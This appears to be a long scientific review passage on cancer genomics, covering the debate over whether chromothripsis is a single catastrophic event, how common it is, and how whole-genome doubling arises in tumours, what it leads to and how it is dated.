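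In the lung cancer line SCLC-21H, the damage produced a rearranged chromosome and a separate DNA circle. The circle contained fifteen fragments of chromosome 8 and carried the growth-promoting gene MYC. Probes for three of these fragments did not detect them on the rearranged chromosome. Their absence would be expected if enzymes had assembled both the chromosome and the circle from a single collection of pieces, although a circle that broke away earlier could leave the same gaps.

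Some samples had three copy-number values, which the researchers attributed to a later duplication of part of the rebuilt chromosome. They did not claim that every rearrangement came from one event.

### The 1,000 simulations

Stephens and colleagues simulated stepwise change 1,000 times, using the 239 rearrangements from SNU-C1, to estimate how many copy-number values it would leave. Each simulation began with an intact chromosome 15 and applied the rearrangements one at a time in random order. If an earlier deletion had removed one of the places involved in a rearrangement, the program discarded that rearrangement. If the chromosome had several copies of a place, the program chose one at random. It recorded the number of copy-number values as the rearrangements accumulated.

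The simulated chromosomes gained copy-number values as they accumulated rearrangements. Chromosomes from the leukaemia patient and three cell lines had far fewer values than simulated chromosomes with similar numbers of rearrangements. The cell lines were SNU-C1, TK10 with 55 rearrangements, and 8505C, a thyroid cancer line with 77. These results led to a working rule that a chromosome with at least 50 breakpoints and no more than three copy-number values had probably shattered.

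The simulations tested only one version of stepwise change, in which rearrangements are independent and equally likely, so they could not rule out stepwise histories that follow other rules.

### The 2014 critique

Kinsella and colleagues obtained the original program, reproduced its results and found that some of the simulated inversions wrongly behaved like duplications. An inversion should change the order of the segments but not their number, so the error created spurious copy-number values. After the correction, one simulated chromosome had 67 breakpoints and only three copy-number values, which satisfied the rule for chromothripsis. SNU-C1, with 239 breakpoints and two values, was still well outside the simulated range.

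The program had also counted copy-number values differently from the researchers who examined the real chromosomes. It included every value, however short the stretch, whereas the researchers ignored short stretches when they counted two values for SNU-C1. Including those stretches gives six. Kinsella and colleagues therefore counted only the values needed to cover 95% of each simulated chromosome. Of the 414 chromosomes with 50 to 55 breakpoints, 16 (3.9%) then had only two or three values. When they also made inversions twice as likely as deletions or duplications at each step, 12.6% of chromosomes with 50 to 59 breakpoints had two or three values. The share fell to 2.6% at 70 to 79 breakpoints and 0.6% at 90 to 99.

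These error rates matter when researchers screen many damaged chromosomes. Stephens and colleagues examined 746 cancer cell lines, of which 96 had a chromosome with more than 50 changes in copy number. Eighteen lines showed the pattern of chromothripsis. If all 96 had changed stepwise, an error rate of 3.9% would produce about four false cases, and a rate of 12.6% about 12. This estimate is rough, because the error rate is lower for chromosomes with many more than 50 breakpoints, but it suggests that false cases could account for some of the 18 and probably not all.

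A further objection was that the simulation could not distinguish shattering from stepwise change. Kinsella and colleagues built a chromosome on the computer using only inversions and deletions, one at a time. The result had 237 breakpoints and two copy-number values. They then ran the simulation on its breakpoints, as Stephens and colleagues had done with those of SNU-C1. The simulated chromosomes again had many more copy-number values than the original. By the 2011 reasoning, this would mean that the original had shattered, even though it had changed stepwise.

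Stepwise changes can exactly reproduce the shattered ten-segment chromosome. Four deletions remove b, d, f and i, leaving a c e g h j. Inverting c and e together gives a −e −c g h j, and then inverting e, g and h separately gives a e −c −g −h j. These eight steps produce the same five breakpoints and the same copy numbers as the shattering.

Kinsella and colleagues used an algorithm to construct similar histories for the three cell lines that Stephens and colleagues had studied most closely. These histories included all the observed breakpoints and some that had not been observed.

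| Cell line | Observed breakpoints | Extra breakpoints | Inversions | Deletions | Duplications | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TK10 | 55 | 12 | 63 | 42 | 3 | 108 |
| 8505C | 77 | 21 | 91 | 56 | 1 | 148 |
| SNU-C1 | 239 | 92 | 321 | 145 | 2 | 468 |

The critique proves that many breakpoints with few copy-number values are not sufficient evidence of a single catastrophe, but it does not show that the stepwise histories are likely. The history for SNU-C1 requires 468 changes to the same copy of one chromosome, almost none of them duplications, and sequencing would have had to miss 92 of the resulting breakpoints. Kinsella and colleagues did not claim that these particular histories had happened. They acknowledged that it was puzzling for so many separate changes to affect a single chromosome, and suggested that an initial injury might make the chromosome prone to more damage,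 as in the breakage-fusion-bridge cycle.

### Stricter criteria and direct evidence

A year before the critique, Peter Campbell, who had worked on the 2011 study, and Jan Korbel had turned that study's arguments into formal criteria. As the review *Chromothripsis and DNA Repair Disorders* (2020) summarises them, the breakpoints should be clustered, and copy number should alternate between one, with loss of heterozygosity, and two, with both parents' versions present. The rearrangements should affect only one parent's chromosome and leave the fragments in random order and orientation. Finally, an analyst should be able to "walk" through the rebuilt chromosome, following each fragment to the next breakpoint until every breakpoint has been used. In the ten-segment example, the walk goes from a to e, then backwards through c, g and h, and ends at j.

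*Whole-genome sequencing reveals novel tandem-duplication hotspots and a prognostic mutational signature*, a 2019 study of stomach cancer, describes statistical tests for two of these criteria. If breaks fall at random along a chromosome, the distances between neighbouring breaks should follow an exponential distribution, so a poor fit suggests that the breaks are clustered. If the joins are random, each of the four types of join should make up about 25% of the total.

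Kinsella and colleagues replied that stepwise changes could also meet these criteria. Their objection is strongest for three of the criteria, which are linked. If all the rearrangements are on one parent's chromosome, for whatever reason, loss of heterozygosity will appear wherever a segment is missing, and the walk will usually be possible. Meeting all three is therefore much weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. The criteria still help rule out other explanations, such as repeated duplications or a mixture of subclones.

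Laboratory work gave a stronger answer. Kinsella and colleagues had doubted that anyone would ever reliably observe chromothripsis directly. The following year, Zhang and colleagues filmed cells with micronuclei and found the chromothripsis pattern in their daughter cells. *Timing the Landmark Events* (2018), a study of kidney cancer, argues that such experiments have answered the critique because they produced all the diagnostic features in a single cell cycle.

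The experiments make shattering the more plausible explanation because they show that a common mistake in cell division can cause it, while the histories with hundreds of inversions and deletions exist only as calculations. The experiments do not correct the problems in the simulation or prove that every chromosome with the pattern has shattered. In 2021, the review *Chromothripsis* described the phenomenon as generally accepted.

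One-off and progressive change can also affect the same chromosome. In one cultured cell line, *A cell-based model system links chromothripsis with hyperploidy* (2015) found signs of both chromothripsis and up to five breakage-fusion-bridge cycles on the same copy of chromosome 8. Some of its segments had reached eight copies. Kinsella and colleagues had warned that allowing for such processes makes the two kinds of change harder to tell apart.

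### Testing whether breaks happened together

A more direct approach is to look for joins that need at least three breaks to be open at the same time. Weinreb, Oesper and Raphael (2014) developed two measures based on this idea in *Open adjacencies and k-breaks*. Each break creates two loose ends, so a chromosome broken in only two places has four. Once enzymes have joined two of them wrongly, the other two can only join each other.

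In the shattered ten-segment chromosome, the left end of c is next to the right end of g. For those ends to join, the chromosome had to break between b and c and between g and h, which also freed the right end of b and the left end of h. If no other breaks had been open, enzymes would have had to join b to h. But the left end of h is next to j, so at least one other break must have been open at the same time. The only alternative is that the chromosome broke twice between the same two segments.

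When the DNA at the other two ends is missing, copy number can provide the evidence. After a simple two-break event, copy number should change by the same amount on both sides of the new join. A mismatch suggests that more than two breaks were open at once. Weinreb and colleagues used this to estimate the share of joins that arose from simultaneous breaks. Let *p* be the share of broken ends where copy number falls. If enzymes join ends at random, the two sides of a join will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the observed share of mismatched joins by this probability gives the estimate. If *p* is 0.5 and 30% of joins are mismatched, the estimate is 60%.

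The researchers applied their measures to 121 cancer genomes that other teams had already analysed. In the 64 genomes from several cancer types, signs of simultaneous breaks appeared in an average of 51% of joins in clusters that the earlier team had classified as one-off events, compared with 21% in groups classified as stepwise. Four of the stepwise groups scored almost as high as the one-off clusters, and on inspection they looked like misclassified one-off events. The other 57 genomes came from prostate cancers, in which an earlier team had looked for chromoplexy, a related event that links breaks on several chromosomes in a chain. The measure correlated well (0.73) with that team's estimates.

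These results show that the methods agree, but not that either is correct, because nobody knew the tumours' true histories. The measures also depend on a chromosome never breaking twice in the same place, whereas Kinsella and colleagues allowed repeated breaks in their stepwise histories. Their history for SNU-C1 has 468 steps and needs more than 900 cuts, but the 239 observed breakpoints provide at most 478 places to make them, so each place would have to break about twice on average. This is possible if some sites are very fragile, but very unlikely if breaks fall at random.

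### How common chromothripsis is

Stephens and colleagues identified 18 of the 746 cell lines they screened, or 2.4%, as cases of chromothripsis. They found a similar share in data from 2,792 cancers, most of them samples taken directly from patients, and concluded that at least 2–3% of cancers had undergone chromothripsis. It appeared to be much more common in bone cancer, where they found it in five of 20 patients. Kinsella and colleagues proposed raising the minimum number of breakpoints from 50 to 100 to avoid most false cases. Only three of the 18 cell lines meet that threshold, which would put the prevalence below 0.5%.

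Both estimates relied on arrays, which measure copy number at set points along the genome but cannot show which pieces have joined. Whole-genome sequencing shows both. The largest of these surveys, *Comprehensive analysis of chromothripsis in 2,658 human cancers using whole-genome sequencing*, applied the program ShatterSeek to the 2,543 tumours with good enough data. The program looks for groups of interleaved rearrangements, whose spans overlap without one containing another. In the ten-segment example, the join between a and e spans b to d, and the join between c and g spans c to g, so the two are interleaved.

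A group must contain at least six rearrangements, with the four types of join in roughly equal numbers. Copy number must also alternate between two values across at least seven neighbouring segments for a high-confidence case, or four to six for a low-confidence one. The program follows joins between chromosomes and applies further tests to exclude tandem duplications and breakage-fusion-bridge cycles. The shattered ten-segment chromosome has enough alternating segments for a high-confidence case, but it would fail because it has only five joins, one fewer than required.

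Cortés-Ciriano and colleagues found high-confidence chromothripsis in 29% of tumours, or 40% when they included low-confidence cases. They found it in every liposarcoma (a cancer of fat tissue), 77% of osteosarcomas (the most common type of bone cancer), and more than half of melanomas, glioblastomas and lung adenocarcinomas. In chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, the disease the original patient had, the rate was only 1.2%.

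| Study | Data | Main requirement | Share with chromothripsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephens and colleagues | Arrays, 746 cell lines | More than 50 copy-number changes, at most three values | 2.4% |
| Kinsella and colleagues | The same cell lines | At least 100 breakpoints, at most three values | 0.4% |
| Cortés-Ciriano and colleagues | Whole genomes, 2,543 tumours | At least seven alternating segments | 29% |
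| Cortés-Ciriano and colleagues | The same tumours | At least four alternating segments | 40% |

An earlier team had found chromothripsis in 23 of 109 prostate cancers. Cortés-Ciriano and colleagues ran that team's software, with the same settings, on their own more sensitive lists of rearrangements and copy numbers, and found it in 49. Using ShatterSeek instead raised the number to 60. Better data therefore account for 26 of the 37 additional cases, and the change of program accounts for the other 11.

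The definition has also widened. Cortés-Ciriano and colleagues included events in which the cell's copying machinery may have jumped from one stretch of DNA to another, because they could not reliably distinguish these from shattering. In tumours with a nearly normal number of chromosomes, about 5% of the clearest cases retained heterozygosity in some or all of the affected region, and these often showed signs of such jumps. The 29% figure is therefore an estimate of how often the pattern occurs, and shattering may not have caused it every time.

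The number of false positives among these cases is hard to estimate. The requirement for seven alternating segments is much less strict than a minimum of 50 breakpoints, although the tests on the joins make up for some of the difference. A separate program identified the same 41 cases as ShatterSeek among 76 pancreatic cancers, but two programs that look for similar patterns can make the same mistakes. The survey found no cases in 78 pilocytic astrocytomas, a type of brain tumour, but this is only weak evidence against false positives because these tumours usually have few rearrangements to misclassify. Cortés-Ciriano and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of genomic instability may have produced some of the patterns. The survey may also have missed real cases, because even chromosomes shattered in the laboratory sometimes have too few rearrangements to qualify, and later damage can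 hide the pattern.

Recent estimates are mostly in line with the higher figures. *Immune pathway activation in gastric cancers with LINE-1 retrotransposon overexpression* (2026) reports chromothripsis in 22 of 100 stomach cancers, a rate similar to the 2020 survey's. The researchers used ShatterSeek but removed three of its high-confidence cases after checking them by eye. The review *Chromoanagenesis in Osteosarcoma* (2025) cites work by Valle-Inclan and colleagues, who found chromothripsis in at least one region of the tumour in 74% of osteosarcoma cases. Only 62% of the regions they analysed had it, so a single sample can miss it. *A single chromosome 3p break initiates clear cell renal cell carcinoma evolution* (Dahiya, van Belzen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of 949 kidney tumours had the hallmarks of chromothripsis at the site where part of chromosome 3 had been lost.

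Myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells, shows especially clearly how the detection method affects the measured rate of chromothripsis. According to *Complex Chromothripsis-like Features in Plasma Cell Myeloma* (2026), early arrays detected it in 1.3% of newly diagnosed patients, high-resolution arrays in about 10% and whole-genome sequencing in 20–30%. The rate rose because researchers could detect smaller pieces and see how they had joined, not because chromosomes were shattering more often.

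The prevalence of chromothripsis is not a measure of how often it helps to cause cancer. In one patient with chordoma, a rare tumour of the spine, Stephens and colleagues found that a single event had probably damaged three tumour suppressors, CDKN2A, WRN and FBXW7. The cells had lost their other copy of CDKN2A through a separate deletion, so the event did not inactivate even that gene by itself. In the 2020 survey, chromothripsis accounted for only 2.1% of the losses of tumour suppressors. It was more prominent in gene amplification, where about 11% of the small amplified regions containing growth-promoting genes lay in shattered parts of the genome.

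## How a cell doubles its genome and what follows

In whole-genome doubling, a cell goes from two sets of chromosomes to four, usually because it copies its DNA and then fails to divide. Between 30% and 40% of human cancers have doubled their genome. Most healthy cells stop dividing after this mistake, but a cell that has lost TP53 can often continue. The extra chromosomes give the cell spare copies of its genes and make its later divisions less accurate. Researchers have used both effects to explain why doubled cells so often take over a tumour. Both may also contribute to chromothripsis, which is more common in doubled cells. In ovarian cancer, doubling can happen late and more than once, although many studies have treated it as a single early event.

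### Four routes to a doubled genome

A cell with the usual 46 chromosomes is diploid, and a doubled cell, with 92, is tetraploid. *The dual role of whole-genome duplication*, a 2025 review, describes four ways a cell can become tetraploid.

In cytokinesis failure, the cell copies its chromosomes and pulls them to opposite ends, but does not split in two. This leaves one cell with two nuclei. If it later divides successfully, each daughter cell gets a single nucleus with a doubled genome. Mitotic slippage happens earlier in division. A checkpoint normally stops the cell from separating its chromosomes until microtubules have attached properly to every one. If the attachments stay faulty for too long, the cell can leave division without separating its chromosomes. In endoreplication, the cell copies its DNA, skips division and copies the DNA again. The remaining route is cell fusion, in which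 two cells merge.

Doubling alone does not make a cell cancerous. *Whole-Genome Doubling as a source of cancer* points out that doubling is common in healthy heart muscle, liver and placenta.

Doubling and chromothripsis can begin with the same mistake. According to *Surviving the Storm*, a single lagging chromosome or a chromosome bridge can stop a cell from splitting in two, so a chromosome that might have ended up in a micronucleus can instead cause the whole genome to double. Worn telomeres and persistent DNA breaks can also make a cell skip division and copy its DNA again.

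Fusion is the hardest route to observe in patients. The best evidence comes from tumours that developed after a bone marrow transplant. *Aneuploidy and complex genomic rearrangements in cancer evolution* describes work that found the donor's DNA in such tumours, a sign that the patient's cells had fused with the donor's. Nobody knows how often each route leads to cancer. The doubled genome is little help in identifying the route, because failed separation, slippage and repeated copying all leave four copies of each chromosome.

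### The p53 barrier

A healthy cell that doubles its genome usually stops before it copies its DNA again. This arrest depends on the tumour suppressor proteins p53 and pRB. *The Role of p53 Mutations in Early and Late Response* cites an experiment in which 95.1% of the tetraploid cells copied their DNA again after researchers depleted p53.

Biologists only partly understand how a cell detects that its genome has doubled. *Cytokinesis failure triggers hippo tumor suppressor pathway activation* (Ganem, Cornils and colleagues, 2014) found that when a cell fails to split in two, it switches on the Hippo pathway, a chain of proteins that restrains growth. One of these proteins, LATS2, inhibits MDM2, which normally disables p53, so p53 builds up. *Whole-Genome Duplication and Genome Instability in Cancer Cells* lists other possible triggers, including surplus centrosomes, the structures that organise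 a dividing cell's microtubules, and DNA damage from the failed division.

If p53 is the main barrier, tumours should usually lose TP53 before they double. *Gene Duplication and Gene Fusion Are Important Drivers of Tumourigenesis* reports that TP53 mutations came first in more than 90% of the cases where geneticists could establish the order. Tumours with a TP53 mutation had doubled 1.8 times as often as those without one. Experiments on fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, also suggest that the order matters. Suppressing p53 while the cells were doubling produced unstable, fast-growing lineages, but suppressing it after stable tetraploid lineages had formed did not.

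The barrier is not absolute, however. *p53 Dependent Centrosome Clustering Prevents Multipolar Mitosis in Tetraploid Cells* describes films of cancer cells that a drug had left with two nuclei. Among these, 91% of the bowel cancer cells, which had working p53, went on to divide, as did 89% of lung cancer cells without p53 and 86% of cervical cancer cells in which a viral protein had inactivated it. These lines may have lost other parts of the barrier, but the result shows that a tumour cell with normal p53 can still divide after doubling. Doubling also occurs in patients' tumours without altered TP53. In advanced prostate cancers that no longer responded to hormone-blocking treatment, *Genomic Determinants of Lethality and Therapeutic Vulnerability in Castration-Resistant Prostate Cancer* (2026) found doubling in 85% of tumours with altered TP53 and 55% of the rest.

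p53 can even help to cause doubling. *Cyclin E-induced replicative stress drives p53-dependent whole-genome duplication* concerns cells in which an overactive protein, cyclin E, disrupts DNA copying. Under this stress, p53 activates p21, a protein that halts the cell cycle, and this can lead the cell to double. A cell might therefore double partly because its p53 works and multiply later because it has lost it.

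### Tumours from doubled cells

The best-known evidence that doubling can lead to cancer comes from an experiment that Fujiwara and colleagues published in 2005, summarised in *Novel Roles for P53*. The researchers took breast cells from mice that lacked p53, isolated tetraploid cells with two nuclei, and compared them with diploid cells. After exposure to a cancer-causing chemical, the tetraploid cells were more likely to grow in soft agar, a jelly in which healthy cells seldom grow because they need a surface to attach to. When the researchers put the cells into mice with weakened immune systems, only the tetraploid cells formed tumours. Both groups lacked p53, so its loss alone could not explain the difference.

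*Nature*, which published the study, has since attached an expression of concern to it. According to the notice, reproduced in Briefly's *Editorial Expression of Concern*, two panels of one figure appear to overlap, and the researchers themselves found another overlap between two control images. Some of the raw data are no longer available, and the editors urge caution about the study's conclusions. An expression of concern is not a retraction, but the case for doubling as a cause of cancer should not depend on this experiment.

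Other experiments support the same conclusion. *A Role for Polyploidy in the Tumorigenicity* used human prostate and breast cells that produced large amounts of Pim-1, a growth-promoting protein. The researchers sorted the cells by DNA content. Only cells with extra sets of chromosomes behaved like tumour cells, although the diploid ones had just as much Pim-1. *Size Does Matter* describes work by Davoli and de Lange on cells that had doubled because their telomeres had worn down. These cells also formed tumours more readily than diploid controls, and the tumours developed more complex sets of chromosomes. In both cases the doubled cells may have had other chromosome abnormalities when they were tested, so the experiments do not show that four intact sets are enough to cause cancer.

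### Recognising a doubled genome

Geneticists detect genome doubling by comparing how many copies of a chromosome come from each parent, using inherited differences in DNA sequence to tell the two versions apart. They cannot just look for four copies of every chromosome, because doubled tumours rarely keep all 92. The table shows some possible histories of one chromosome.

| History | Copies from each parent | Total | Larger parental number |
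|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 + 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Doubling | 2 + 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Doubling, then loss of one copy | 2 + 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Loss of one copy, then doubling | 2 + 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gain of one copy, no doubling | 2 + 1 | 3 | 2 |

The total copy number can mislead, because a chromosome with a normal total of two may have lost one parent's version and then doubled the other. The larger of the two parental copy numbers is more useful, since it usually stays at two or more after doubling even when the cell loses some copies. A single chromosome is still weak evidence, because gaining one copy gives the same result as doubling and then losing one. But if the larger number is at least two across most of the genome, one doubling is a much simpler explanation than many separate gains.

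*Evidence of active whole-genome doubling (WGD) subclones in non-WGD tumors* applied this test to individual cells from 26 ovarian and breast cancer samples. The cells fell into two distinct groups, 27,484 that had doubled their genomes and 12,550 that had not. The doubled cells had a median of 2.8 sets of chromosomes, well below four, and the others had a median of 1.8. Most of the doubled cells had doubled once, but in two ovarian tumours some cells appeared to have doubled twice.

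Doubling is harder to detect when geneticists sequence the DNA of many cells together. Sequencing measures how much DNA comes from each region relative to the rest, so a genome that has doubled but not otherwise changed looks normal. Later losses of chromosomes can reveal the doubling. Losing one of a diploid cell's two copies of a chromosome halves the amount of that DNA, whereas losing one of a tetraploid cell's four copies reduces it by a quarter. But in a mixed sample, a fall of a quarter could also mean that the cells are diploid and half of them have lost one copy. Sequencing each cell separately removes this ambiguity.

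### How common doubling is

The largest surveys give fairly similar figures. Bielski and colleagues (2018) found genome doubling in almost 30% of 9,692 patients with advanced cancer, and Quinton and colleagues found it in about 36% of some 10,000 primary tumours (tumours at the original site) of 32 types. Both figures are taken from *Gene Duplication and Gene Fusion Are Important Drivers of Tumourigenesis*, which also gives 56% for metastases (tumours that have spread to other organs). The most recent review, *Translating whole‐genome doubling into precision medicine in cancer* (Lee, Lim and Bhin, 2026), puts the overall share at about 30–40%.

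The rate of doubling varies widely around the average between cancers. Doubling is rare in the most common type of kidney cancer and very common in osteosarcoma, where chromothripsis is also unusually frequent. The higher rate in metastases may apply only to some cancer types, according to *Aneuploidy and complex genomic rearrangements in cancer evolution*. Prostate cancer could be one of them. *Pan-cancer analysis of whole-genome doubling and its association with patient prognosis* lists it among the cancers where doubling is uncommon, yet more than half of the treatment-resistant prostate tumours had doubled genomes, whether or not TP53 was altered.

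Patients with tumours whose genomes have doubled tend to die sooner, but the doubling may not be the reason. Bielski and colleagues found shorter survival regardless of the patient's age, the type of cancer or TP53 status. The prostate cancer study also found shorter survival, but the difference largely disappeared when the researchers accounted for TP53 status. In prostate cancer, at least, doubling may mainly be a sign that the tumour has lost p53.

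### Spare copies of essential genes

Doubled cells may succeed because their extra gene copies protect them against harmful mutations. Tumour cells reproduce asexually, so a lineage cannot replace a damaged gene with a working copy from another lineage, and damage builds up. Vendramin and colleagues suggest that doubling may slow this build-up, particularly in cells that have already lost one parent's version of many genes.

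A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a cell has only one copy of each of 100 essential genes, and over some period each copy has a 1% chance of acquiring a mutation that disables it. The probability that all 100 still work is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the genome doubles first, a gene fails only if mutations disable both of its copies. Assuming mutations hit each copy independently, the probability of this is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The probability that all 100 genes still have a working copy is then 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

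The benefit of doubling depends on how many copies of each gene the cell had before. With two copies of every essential gene, a diploid cell would already keep all 100 genes working about 99% of the time, so doubling could add at most one percentage point. Spare copies should therefore matter most in tumours with extensive loss of heterozygosity. Doubling also protects only against later mutations. If a gene's only copy is already broken, doubling gives the cell two broken copies. Doubling also protects tumour suppressors, which may be one reason why tumours tend to lose TP53 before they double.

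López and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in lung cancers. They found that doubling often went together with extensive loss of heterozygosity, as *Targeting Loss of Heterozygosity* describes. They then compared the mutations within stretches of DNA that had lost one parent's version, separating those that arose before doubling from those that arose after.

López and colleagues measured selection by the ratio of protein-altering mutations to silent ones, adjusted for how often each kind arises by chance. If about three mutations in four would alter a protein, there should be three altering mutations for every silent one when selection has no effect. If there are only two, the adjusted ratio is about 0.67, which suggests that a third of the altering mutations have disappeared because the cells carrying them died or were outgrown by others. The team found signs of this selection against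 the loss of essential genes before doubling but not after it, as the explanation predicts.

The result is indirect, because nobody watched cells survive mutations that would otherwise have killed them. Researchers also disagree about how strongly selection removes harmful mutations from tumours. *Cancer genomes tolerate deleterious coding mutations through somatic copy number amplifications* notes that most genes show no detectable sign of such selection, although many mutations slow cells down in laboratory tests. Its explanation is that extra normal copies of a gene mask the damage. Cells can also get these copies by gaining a single region, so buffering does not require the whole genome to double.

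### More errors and more tolerance of them

Another explanation is that doubled cells make more chromosome errors and survive them better, which gives selection more variants to act on. Dewhurst and colleagues (2014) grew tetraploid cells from a stable bowel cancer line over a long period. These cells made about twice as many errors as diploid cells because they had twice as many chromosomes; the error rate per chromosome did not rise. They also tolerated abnormal chromosomes better. As a result, the tetraploid lines accumulated abnormalities that did not become established in the diploid ones.

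Gemble and colleagues (2022) studied cells immediately after doubling and found heavy DNA damage within a single round of copying. The cells started to copy twice the usual amount of DNA before they had made enough of the proteins needed to copy it, so copying stalled and DNA broke. This can be consistent with the earlier result, because Dewhurst and colleagues studied the descendants of cells that had survived doubling, while many of the newly doubled cells in the 2022 study might never have founded a lineage. The damage may be greatest just after doubling and then subside.

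Extra centrosomes can also disrupt division. A dividing cell normally has two centrosomes, one at each end, but a doubled cell can have four. It may then pull its chromosomes in three or four directions, which often leaves daughter cells with too few chromosomes to survive, or it may gather the centrosomes into two groups and divide almost normally. *Whole-Genome Duplication and Genome Instability in Cancer Cells* points out that errors are common even in the second case, because microtubules from both ends can attach to the same chromatid and make it lag. In a cell with two nuclei, one nucleus can also force the other to divide too early, damaging the second nucleus's DNA much as division damages a half-copied chromosome from a micronucleus.

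The two explanations are compatible. Instability creates new variants, which spare copies do not, but most of those variants are harmful. Spare copies can help a cell survive errors, so a lineage without spare copies might not last long enough to benefit from instability.

Doubling often doesn't help a cell straight away, and neither explanation requires it to. *Tetraploidy-Associated Genetic Heterogeneity Confers Chemo-Radiotherapy Resistance to Colorectal Cancer Cells* compared diploid and tetraploid versions of three bowel cancer cell lines. The tetraploid cells grew more slowly in all three, but in non-cancerous RPE-1 cells they grew faster. Many doubled cells may therefore have to survive a period of slower growth before their spare copies or new variants help them.

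### From doubling to shattering

If doubled cells make more errors and tolerate them better, chromothripsis should be more common in these cells. Mardin and colleagues tested this in *A cell-based model system links chromothripsis with hyperploidy*. They removed TP53 from RPE-1 cells and obtained one line that stayed diploid and another that spontaneously gained extra sets of chromosomes. They treated both lines with a low dose of doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug that breaks DNA. They then grew colonies from single cells and kept those that could grow in soft agar.

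The 36 colonies from the line with extra chromosomes had an average of 42 places in the genome where copy number changed, compared with 18 in the 40 diploid colonies. The two original lines might have differed in other ways, so the researchers doubled the diploid line's genome with a drug that blocks cell separation. The 22 colonies from this new line had an average of 34 changes. The extra chromosomes therefore probably caused most of the difference.

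The researchers then sequenced 29 colonies with extra chromosomes and 29 diploid colonies in more detail. They confirmed chromothripsis in seven of the colonies with extra chromosomes and none of the diploid ones. With a different DNA-breaking drug, chromothripsis appeared in two of 12 colonies with extra chromosomes and none of 12 diploid ones. The numbers are small, but all nine cases were in doubled lines.

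The experiment could not show whether chromosomes shatter more often in doubled cells or whether doubled cells are just more likely to survive the damage. The researchers sequenced only colonies that had passed the soft agar test, and found no shattered chromosomes in control experiments without it. A diploid cell with a shattered chromosome might have died before anyone could examine it.

Mardin and colleagues found a similar association in 45 medulloblastomas of a subtype in which chromothripsis is linked to inherited TP53 mutations. Five of the 11 tumours with extra sets of chromosomes had chromothripsis, compared with two of the 34 diploid ones. Loss of TP53 could explain some of this association, because it makes both doubling and chromothripsis more common. The cell experiment is stronger evidence on this point because neither group of cells had p53.

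Copy number in the tumours also helps show whether shattering or doubling came first. If a chromosome shatters before the genome doubles, the cell copies the damaged chromosome too, and copy number along it alternates in steps of two. If the genome doubles first, only one of the four copies shatters, and the steps are of one. Outside regions that had multiplied on circular DNA, Mardin and colleagues found mostly steps of one in the medulloblastomas, which suggests that doubling came first.

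Doubling can therefore raise the risk of chromothripsis, because surplus centrosomes make more chromosomes lag and end up in micronuclei, and because spare chromosome copies help the cell survive the damage. Conversely, a lagging chromosome can cause doubling.

Genome doubling and chromothripsis can also share a cause. When Mardin and colleagues depleted TRF2, a protein that protects telomeres, and added drugs to help the cells get through division, the cells gained extra sets of chromosomes and two cases of chromothripsis appeared. In patients, *Divergent trajectories to structural diversity impact patient survival* (2025) identified two evolutionary paths among 324 ovarian cancers. One involved a defect in DNA repair, and the other combined genome doubling with frequent chromothripsis, breakage-fusion-bridge cycles and circular DNA. Finding these events together does not show which caused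 which, but it means geneticists should not assume they are independent when calculating how likely a tumour is to have both.

### Doubling that continues in ovarian cancer

High-grade serous ovarian cancer, the most common and aggressive form of the disease, long seemed to double its genome early. *Distinct Genomic Profiles Are Associated with Treatment Response and Survival in Ovarian Cancer* found doubling in 61% of 132 ovarian cancer samples, most of which were high-grade serous. The rate was 68% in samples from the original disease and 59% in samples from relapses, which the researchers took as a sign that tumours double early. But classifying each sample as doubled or not cannot show whether some of its cells doubled later or more than once.

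*Distinct evolutionary trajectories of primary high-grade serous ovarian cancers* had already examined 31 samples from six patients and found genome doubling in only some of the samples from the same person. The only mutation shared by all the samples was in TP53. In those patients, p53 was lost in the common ancestor, but some of the doubling must have happened in later branches.

McPherson and colleagues (2025) studied this question in individual cells. They sequenced more than 30,000 cells from 70 samples, taken from 41 patients before any treatment, according to *New Insights Into Ovarian Cancer* from Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer centre that led the work. In 66% of the tumours, more than eight in ten cells had doubled their genomes at least once. The researchers arranged the cells in family trees to work out where doubling had occurred. Some doublings were on the trunk,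 in an ancestor of all the sampled cells, and others were on later branches. Some tumours had undergone several doublings.

The doubled cells had lost more chromosomes and contained more micronuclei, as the instability explanation predicts. DNA that spills from ruptured micronuclei should activate STING, a signalling pathway that alerts the immune system. Yet STING was less active in tumours where most cells had doubled, and tumours with few doubled cells were more likely to provoke inflammation. Suppressing STING may allow unstable cells to survive, although comparing tumours at a single time point cannot show whether the suppression came before or after the doubling.

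Doubling can also continue in tumours classed as undoubled. *Evidence of active whole-genome doubling (WGD) subclones in non-WGD tumors* found doubled cells in ovarian and breast tumours in which most cells had not doubled. Sequencing a mixture of cells could easily miss such a minority. The 30–40% figure therefore estimates the share of tumours that consist largely of doubled cells, and the share with any doubled cells must be higher.

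These findings are compatible with early doubling. When nearly every cell in a tumour has a doubled genome, the simplest explanation is often that a common ancestor's genome doubled. Because doubling continues, though, an early event is only part of the history. Each doubling is sudden for the cell in which it happens, but over the life of the tumour doublings can recur at some rate, as errors like lagging chromosomes do. A tumour without a successful doubled clone at diagnosis could still produce one later.

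It is less certain how much these late doublings matter for patients. Many newly doubled cells may die or stop dividing, so finding a few in a sample does not show that a dangerous subclone is growing. But some doublings do seem to matter. *Extracellular Vesicle-Associated Epithelial–Mesenchymal Plasticity (EMP) as a Driver of Metastatic Evolution* describes work that followed ovarian cancers through treatment, in which the drug-resistant clones often had chromothripsis and additional doublings. Most of these clones existed before treatment and expanded during it. *A tumor profiling resource for ovarian cancer* (2026) found doubling in 43% of samples, mainly from patients who had relapsed, whereas the earlier study of 132 samples found no excess among relapsed patients. Samples from the same patients before treatment and at relapse would be needed to tell whether doubled clones become more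 common as the disease progresses.

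## How the events are dated

Geneticists date a duplication in a tumour by counting mutations. Mutations that predate the duplication appear on both copies of the chromosome, while later ones appear on only one, so the proportions of the two show how early the duplication happened. Studies using this method place the first step of many kidney cancers in childhood or adolescence, 30 to 50 years before diagnosis. They also suggest that genome doubling can precede diagnosis by several years, and in ovarian cancer by more than a decade. All these dates depend on the mutation rate. If the rate rises as a tumour develops, assuming a constant rate makes events look earlier than they were. This matters less for the childhood dates in kidney cancer than for the dates of genome doubling.

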